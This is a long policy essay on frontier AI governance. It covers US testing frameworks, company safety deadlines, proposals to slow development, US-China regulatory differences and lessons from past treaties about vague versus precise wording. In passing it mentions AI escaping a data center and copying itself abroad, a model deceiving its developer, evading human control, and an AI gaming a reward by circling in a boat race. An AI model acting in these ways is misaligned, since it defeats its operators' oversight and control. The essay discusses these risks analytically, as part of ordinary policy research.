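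A statutory system would normally include approval criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. Under the American framework, a developer may have to guess what officials will object to. Outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The vague wording here gave the government more power over companies, unlike the qualifiers in the Paris Call, which mostly protect companies from having to do more.

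Officials had little experience judging such models, which is an argument for leaving the framework loose. But as Sunstein warned, a loose standard depends on trust in the people who apply it. Anthropic had less reason than most companies to trust officials, because it was in court with the same administration over its designation as a supply chain risk.

### Deadlines for the White House Accord

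The companies that signed the Accord on September 29 made voluntary commitments. The Accord's title is confusing because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, and that a September 29 executive order told federal agencies to do the same without changing the legal definition.

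On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for AI safety measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These deadlines make part of the Accord checkable. In January anyone can ask Meta who its auditor is, and if Meta can't name one, it has probably missed its deadline. None of the other three texts sets a company a task with a deadline.

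But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are out, an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether those procedures are good enough. The companies also choose their auditors, which is normal in finance, but financial auditors work to detailed accounting rules and can lose their license for ignoring them. AI auditors don't yet have an equivalent, and New York City's experience with bias audits shows how much an auditor can leave out when the rules are loose. How much the Accord requires will depend mainly on the January standards.

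### The dispute over pacing AI development

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter was easy to agree on because it asked for tools without specifying how fast development should go. Employees who wanted a long halt could sign it alongside those who only wanted the option of stopping in an emergency.

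In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the call, even though they compete fiercely. The call did not specify who would slow down, by how much or on whose orders.

The first detailed answer to become public was a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety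 backlash*.

The bill included a government power to block dangerous models, but the requirement to go to court could make that power narrower than its supporters would expect. "Imminent" is a demanding standard, and a government that suspected a model could help build a weapon might have no evidence that anyone was about to use it that way.

In November, Amodei published a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

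Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and immediately uses it to develop the next. If nothing else changed, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about eight months and a 90-day wait to about nine, so progress would be a quarter to a third slower. The actual effect could be much smaller if the company used the time for other work, or split one large improvement into several that were each too small to count as "much stronger." Legislators would have to define that phrase, and they would face the same problems as the companies that tried to define "significant" help with a biological weapon.

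David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were seeking rules that would serve their own interests. The charge is plausible for some of the plan, because a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because a company protecting its lead would have little reason to ask for a rule that gave competitors two or three months to catch up.

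Objections multiplied as Anthropic and Amodei went into detail, with safety advocates thinking the bill did too little and Sacks thinking the plan did too much. Neither Sacks nor the safety advocates were among the executives who had backed the September call, so their objections don't show that the coalition broke up. The executives' agreement would be harder to maintain if Congress asked Altman, Hassabis and Musk to accept a particular waiting period.

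### Are rival powers converging?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that governments are already agreeing on narrow, practical measures, whatever happens to declarations. The opinion article, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. The article identifies four shared worries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It points to compute thresholds, testing before release, incident reporting and a planned protocol between the United States and China.

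If this were right, it would be the kind of agreement on particulars that Sunstein recommends. But the rules have less in common than the article suggests:

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations in California's law; no federal threshold | 10^25 operations | No figure in the 2025 national framework |
| Testing before release | Government access for up to 30 days, officially voluntary | The developer tests and reports to the Commission | Compulsory assessment of public chatbots, largely for forbidden content |
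| Incident reporting | To state authorities, within 24 hours to 15 days in California | To EU authorities, within days for the most serious incidents | To national authorities, within hours for serious cybersecurity incidents |

**Compute thresholds.** The amount of computing used to train a model is an attractive threshold because governments can measure it without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of training tokens and then by six, because each parameter requires about two operations to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

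Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model posed a systemic risk, while California's law on frontier developers would not count it as a frontier model. GCSP suggests combining a test of what the model can do with an international threshold of between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, which would leave negotiators to agree on a figure within a tenfold range.

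South Korea's AI law does use roughly 10^26 operations as a reference point, together with a system's abilities and effects on society. But the American federal proposal that GCSP cites, the Great American AI Act, was only a discussion draft when the article came out. The article also puts China's framework from TC260, the country's committee for cybersecurity standards, "near the same marker." TC260's September 2025 edition grades risks by where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. It doesn't give a number of operations, so the claim of agreement on 10^26 is weakest for China, where agreement would matter most.

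China could accept such a threshold and give up fairly little. DeepSeek's V3 model used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10^26. A rule set at that level would have covered the largest American models but not V3. An American negotiator would probably want a lower threshold or a test of models' abilities, and agreement on abilities is much harder.

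Governments on all sides support testing AI models before release, but they test for different things. The American framework focuses on cybersecurity. For China, GCSP cites a voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. China's binding rules require companies to assess public chatbots before launch, and the technical document that explains how lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values." At least 90 percent of a model's answers to a sample of questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer.

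Chinese and American regulators could therefore agree that developers should test models before release, but have almost nothing to compare when they exchanged results. They may also mean different things by manipulation, the third of the four shared worries. Officials in Washington may be thinking of foreign propaganda, and those in Beijing of criticism of the Communist Party.

The rules on incident reporting look more alike, because each requires someone to tell the authorities quickly, but they cover different events. GCSP lists the theft of a model's weights among the incidents that California's law covers, but the law counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents give most operators four hours to report a serious one, but they are about attacks on networks, so they might not cover a model that deceived its developer.

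All these reports also go to the company's own authorities. If a model escaped from an American data center and copied itself to servers in Singapore, Singapore's government would want to know within hours, but none of these laws would require the company to tell it. GCSP proposes a shared reporting window of 72 hours, which would help only if governments also agreed to pass on what they learned.

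**The US-China protocol.** In May 2026, according to GCSP, Bessent told CNBC that the US and Chinese governments planned a protocol to keep the most capable models from terrorists and similar groups. Of the four measures, this is the most promising as an agreement on specifics, because neither government wants a terrorist group to have expert help with a biological weapon.

But Bessent was describing an intention, and no public text appears to specify what either side has to do. The hardest question is what the protocol would mean for open models. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and nobody can keep a published model away from terrorists. An American official might therefore expect the protocol to restrict publication, while a Chinese official might expect it to cover only stolen models and suspicious customers, leaving China's developers free to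 keep publishing. Both could announce the same protocol, but their disagreement would emerge when someone asked whether it covered the next open model.

China's proposals put more weight on access. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports testing, sharing information about threats and managing risks by level, so Beijing accepts much of the safety agenda in principle. The plan also calls for open-source cooperation, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. When Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He was presumably thinking in part of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

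At the same event Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. China wants it to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and narrow the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that don't. Governments that felt left out of meetings in London or Paris have good reason to be interested. If the organization wrote technical standards, it could also help turn "testing" into a common procedure.

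The Paris Call's signatories looked for common test methods in a different body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States but not China. If the network and the Shanghai organization each write their own tests, a developer could pass one set and fail the other, and American and Chinese officials would still have no agreed way to tell whether a model was too dangerous to release.

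## Whether ambiguity helps or harms coordination on frontier AI

Vague wording has let the United States and China sign the same declarations on frontier AI, at Bletchley and again in New Delhi. Defenders of strategic ambiguity see these declarations as a step toward firmer rules, while critics think they make such rules less likely. Older treaties offer some evidence on who is right, because governments have tried both vague and precise wording on weapons, water, human rights and pollution.

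### The case for ambiguity

Ambiguity makes rivals more willing to meet. If Britain had asked governments at Bletchley to name the level of AI capability at which a developer must stop, several would probably have refused to take part, perhaps including the United States and China. A vague text let their officials meet, and officials who know each other can exchange warnings even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

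Ambiguity also lets people postpone decisions until they know more. In 2023 the Biden administration told developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Since late 2024, developers have made models much more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation. A treaty that adopted such a threshold in 2023 would have missed this change, and its members might have needed years to amend it.

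Vague promises can help people who want their own government to change. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the Soviet Union and its allies accepted a general pledge to respect human rights, mainly because they wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. Dissidents soon used the pledge against their governments. In Czechoslovakia, the founders of Charter 77 cited it in a petition that hundreds of people signed, and the government could hardly call the pledge foreign propaganda after signing it. The police still harassed and jailed many of the petitioners, and the regime lasted until 1989. An official who wants safety rules in Beijing or Washington could use an AI declaration in the same way, though it might take as long to have an effect.

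Finally, a vague principle can't lock in a bad measure.

### How precise rules go wrong

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how precise rules fail. Lawmakers often can't state their real purpose in a form anyone can check, so they regulate a proxy, something easier to observe that they hope tracks it. The rule is misspecified if the proxy doesn't serve the purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of winning. The system learned to drive in circles, collecting the same bonuses over and over while crashing into other boats, and never finished the race.

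A proxy can be too narrow. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth." The Soviet Union then developed a missile that could avoid American early-warning radar. It entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circuit, so technically it was never in orbit and the treaty allowed it.

A proxy can also go out of date, which is the main worry for AI. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons programs. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit repeatedly, to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then anyone could link cheap machines into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, and the limit had little to do with the danger. The government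 kept using this measure until 2006.

Limits on training computation have the same weakness. Computing gets cheaper, so a growing number of harmless projects cross a fixed limit. Training methods also improve, so newer models can be dangerous even when their training stays below the limit. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

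This is a good argument against permanent numbers, but a weaker one for vagueness, because vague rules can miss their purpose too. An American law against hacking prohibits using a computer "without authorization," and prosecutors charged people who had merely broken a website's terms of service. The Institute's paper recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing regularly whether the proxy still serves it, and updating the rule quickly. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there, and a year later the department updated its rule to restrict the modified chips as well. A single agency can make such an update on its own authority, but a treaty would need a procedure for it.

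### The case against ambiguity

A vague agreement may reassure people who ought to stay worried. When leaders announce that AI must remain under human control, voters may conclude that someone is dealing with the problem, and legislators may feel less pressure to act. This effect is plausible but hard to measure.

People also interpret open questions to suit themselves, often sincerely. In experiments published in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit using the same case documents. When participants knew which side they were on before reading the documents, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it only afterward. This counts against waiting to define terms. Governments would learn more about AI in the meantime, but they would also learn which definitions would hurt their own companies,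 and might then find it harder to agree.

A vague promise gives inspectors little to check. They can count the chips in a data center, but they can't establish whether a government acted "as appropriate." Chatham House, a British think tank, points out in an analysis that enforcement becomes impossible when parties keep disputing what counts as compliance.

Delay also does more harm when a technology changes quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two years, the time the governments in Geneva have given themselves to write a text on autonomous weapons. If the trend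 lasts, diplomats who negotiate at the usual speed will be arguing about models that developers replaced long ago. But it may not last, and longer software tasks aren't the same as greater danger.

### What states did with firm and flexible wording

It's usually hard to tell whether a treaty's wording affects what governments do, because they tend to write firmly about easy duties and vaguely about hard ones. They may then carry out the easy duties just because they are easy. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, studied an unusual agreement whose drafters had little chance to fit the wording to the difficulty of each duty.

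In 1991, about 50 people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, which are public bodies that investigate abuses and advise governments. Few represented governments. Four participants privately drafted a set of principles, which the meeting adopted without debate on the last day. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged in a non-binding resolution in 1993.

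The Paris Principles used firm wording, such as "shall," for some features of a good national human rights institution, and "may" or a caveat for others. They omitted several others, partly because the drafters ran out of time and knew little about how such institutions worked in Latin America. Experts later rated the firmly worded features no easier to implement than the flexibly worded ones.

Linos and Pegram checked institutions in 107 countries for 22 features. Institutions created after the meeting had a 74 percent chance of having a feature that was firmly worded in the text, compared with 55 percent for one that the text didn't mention. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving a feature out of the text.

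They also compared institutions created before and after the meeting. These are their estimates of the chance that an institution had a given feature:

| Wording | All countries | Democracies | Authoritarian states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 65% before, 78% after | 65% before, 76% after | 65% before, 81% after |
| Flexible | 65% before, 58% after | 65% before, 64% after | 64% before, 44% after |

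The fall from 64 to 44 percent suggests that a weak promise is not always better than none. Governments that wanted approval but disliked scrutiny probably did what critics could easily check and cut back on the rest. Linos and Pegram are more cautious about this comparison because it covers different countries before and after and includes only 30 authoritarian states.

Politicians in Chile, by then a democracy, used the flexible wording in this way. Advocates wanted the country's new institution, created in 2009, to handle individual complaints, as others in Latin America did. A minister replied that the Paris Principles did not require this, and the institution did not get that power.

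AI companies are in a similar position if they want credit for safety but find it costly. On this evidence, the companies that signed the Paris Call are more likely to keep their unqualified promise to disclose their models' known risks than their promise to admit outside evaluators "where appropriate."

However, Linos and Pegram measured the features that institutions had on paper, not how well they protected people. They also acknowledge that flexible wording might work better when governments have bargained over it themselves. They found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created institutions sooner if the firm terms had been looser. This matters for AI because an agreement could hardly work without China.

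### Water, biological weapons and the ozone layer

The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan left important questions about water open. The two countries agreed to cooperate to find Jordan another 50 million cubic meters a year, but the treaty didn't specify where the water would come from or who would pay. It also had no rule for sharing a shortage. During a severe drought in 1999, Israel proposed cutting its deliveries, and Jordan protested.

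Fischhendler (2008) used this agreement in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* to study how ambiguity that helps negotiators finish a treaty can cause trouble later. When political and water conditions were unstable, the parties saw each clarification as part of a wider dispute, which made clarifying anything much harder. Past a threshold, disagreements could escalate very quickly. In frontier AI, a surprisingly capable model could have the same effect as the drought. Governments that had agreed to prevent "unacceptable" risks would have to decide what "unacceptable" meant during a crisis, while suspecting each other's motives.

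The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has an open-ended rule. It prohibits biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, without listing them. This wording has stayed useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly expanded its own weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

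Making anthrax weapons broke the Biological Weapons Convention on any reading, so more precise wording would not have helped much. Other countries needed a way to detect violations. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose companies' secrets.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the UN has since joined, is the best example for people who want precise limits. It named eight chemicals that damage the ozone layer and required richer countries to halve their use of five of them by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew and companies developed substitutes, governments tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to phase out those five chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996, with more time for developing countries. Members can tighten the limit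 on a listed chemical for everyone by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members, without each country ratifying the change.

Defenders of ambiguity can credit it with part of this success, because a vague treaty came first. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required governments to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer. When British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica two months later, governments already had a forum in which to respond.

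None of these agreements is a close match for one on frontier AI:

| Agreement | How it resembles frontier AI | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Principles | Voluntary, and signatories want approval but may dislike the duties | A government that complies doesn't fall behind a rival |
| Israeli-Jordanian water agreement | Conditions can change suddenly, and the parties distrust each other | Only two parties, and they can measure water |
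| Biological Weapons Convention | The same equipment has peaceful and dangerous uses, and companies have secrets | Small laboratories are easy to hide, while training a frontier model takes a huge data center |
| Montreal Protocol | A few companies and countries dominate production, and the evidence keeps changing | The chemicals were easy to measure and had substitutes, and they offered no military advantage |

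Nobody can yet measure a model's danger as reliably as a customs officer can weigh a chemical. But governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's procedure for changing limits even if their first AI limits were crude.

### An invented comparison of two pacts

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between wide membership and firm duties. Suppose three actors do all frontier AI development, with shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent, and each creates risk in proportion to its share. All three will sign a vague pact, which cuts their risky conduct by 10 percent. A precise pact cuts its members' risky conduct by 80 percent and has no effect on anyone else.

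| Pact | Who signs | Calculation | Total cut in risky conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | All three | 100% × 10% | 10% |
| Precise | The smallest | 15% × 80% | 12% |
| Precise | The smallest and the middle one | 40% × 80% | 32% |
| Precise | The smallest and the largest | 75% × 80% | 60% |
| Precise | All three | 100% × 80% | 80% |

The precise pact does slightly better even if only the smallest actor signs, but small changes reverse that result. If the vague pact cut risky conduct by 15 percent instead of 10, it would do better. The precise pact would also lose its advantage if a sixth of the risky work the smallest actor gave up moved to its rivals. If vague wording achieves nothing, as Linos and Pegram's main result suggests, the precise pact is better even with only the smallest actor. Whether the largest actor joins matters far more than any of these changes.

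A vague pact might help persuade the largest actor to join a precise one later. Suppose that negotiators who seek a precise pact from the start always sign up the smallest actor, which brings a 12 percent cut, and have a 20 percent chance of also signing up the largest, which adds 48 percent. Their expected cut is 12% + 0.2 × 48%, or 21.6 percent. Other negotiators start with a vague pact that brings a 10 percent cut, then switch to the precise one after two years. To match the first group's average over four years, their two years of meetings would have to raise the largest actor's chance of joining from 20 to about 44 percent.

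That calculation treats every year as equally dangerous. If AI is quickly becoming more dangerous, the later years matter more. Starting with a vague pact then becomes more attractive if it leads to a stronger one before the most dangerous years, but much less attractive if the talks drag on through them.

The weakest assumption may be that an actor's risk is proportional to its share of development. If any one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a pact could cover 85 percent of development and still fail because the smallest actor stayed out.

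### Where negotiators could start

One approach is to begin with narrow agreements between the United States and China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share information about emerging threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

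Even these modest steps can mean different things to each side. Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the two presidents' May summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* came out. Narrow agreements may also not lead to broader ones. The two governments could exchange warnings about terrorists for years while their companies raced to build more dangerous models.

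Some researchers want a precise treaty with inspections. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress toward such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

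The draft would prohibit training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

The limits on training and on chips reinforce each other. If each H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations but four years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore fairly easily train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a prohibited one. The coalition would look for larger hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

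Better algorithms would gradually let people build stronger models below the limits, so the draft would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence. Vague wording is a problem here again, since much ordinary research makes AI more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and the risk that inspections would reveal sensitive information. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

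Chatham House's explanation for this is the best objection to the draft. The United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its companies when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining its models' weights and training. The draft's plan to monitor chips partly addresses China's concern, but inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

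Others are more optimistic about checking compliance. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims they can check. It cautions that some of the methods are less mature than others and need further testing.

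Chatham House thinks that a serious system may emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. Nuclear power offers some support for this view. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of such accidents. But they moved that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Without such preparation, governments might rush into a rule that addressed only the latest accident. The first crisis could also do so much harm that better rules afterward would not make up for it.

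Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) attributes much of the lack of action to a more basic confusion about what "AI" means. Some people use the term for chatbots, while others mean ordinary machine learning or a future superintelligence. They also disagree about how large AI's effects will be. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a modest economic effect over decades, while Dario Amodei expects AI to transform nearly everything quickly.

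Negotiators can often regulate something without first defining the whole subject, as they did in the Montreal Protocol by listing eight chemicals. Agreeing on a definition also might not resolve other disputes. Acemoglu and Amodei could define AI the same way and still disagree about its future, because their forecasts differ.

Some countries may benefit from this ambiguity. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states," which have their own technical ability and ties to both the United States and China. By delaying commitments, they can keep access to both countries' technology and markets. They can also act as brokers, for example by certifying AI systems for rivals that can't verify each other's claims. That could be useful, but a country that gains influence from ambiguity has less reason to help end it. Both powers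 would also have to trust the broker, and China may find it harder to trust India now that India has joined the American-led Pax Silica.

### Agreeing now on how to decide later

Negotiators can agree on a vague principle and a procedure for making it specific, the simplest being a review date. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* proposes that major evaluation frameworks expire unless someone shows that their measures still work, because developers and models adapt to any test that matters. Volkswagen similarly adapted to emissions tests by using software that detected a test and changed how the engine ran. The essay also recommends using several measures together, so that a good score on one can't hide a bad result on another.

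An expiry date lets anyone who would prefer no rule wait for it to lapse, but a review without an expiry date may change nothing. De Bruyne, Fischhendler and Haftel (2020), in *Design and Change in Transboundary Freshwater Agreements*, found that most treaties on shared rivers and lakes stay as they are. Some of them may have worked well enough, but governments that plan to fill in the details of an AI agreement later shouldn't assume that they will do so.

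An agreement can also name a body to specify its terms. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without passing a new law. But the body in charge may miss its deadlines or include many people from the companies it helps regulate, as the Act's missing standard on human oversight shows.

Another option is to put thresholds, tests and lists of reportable incidents in annexes that members can amend without reopening the whole treaty. The voting rule then matters a great deal. The whaling convention of 1946 lets three-quarters of its voting members change the catch limits, but a country that objects in time is not bound by the change. When the members voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, Norway objected, and it still hunts whales. The United States and China would probably demand a similar right to opt out, or a small council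 that they control. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives them such a council, which can adjust the treaty's thresholds.

A default rule takes effect if later talks fail. Suppose governments gave themselves 18 months to define an unacceptable biological risk. They could agree in advance that, if they missed the deadline, they would block the release of any model trained with more than 10^27 operations until outside evaluators had tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The largest developers would have a reason to want the talks to succeed, because stalling would leave them with a rule they disliked.

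The US Congress tried something like this in 2011, when it scheduled automatic budget cuts that both parties disliked and that would take effect if a committee failed to agree on a better plan. The committee failed anyway, and the cuts began in 2013. A default may not produce an agreement, but it prevents a failed negotiation from leaving everything as it was. It can also deter a government that expects to lose the later argument.

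To reassure countries that feared acting alone, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined. Under a similar rule, the precise pact in the invented comparison would start only if the largest actor and at least one other signed. The smaller two could then commit without worrying that the largest would take advantage of their restraint, but the largest could block the pact by staying out.
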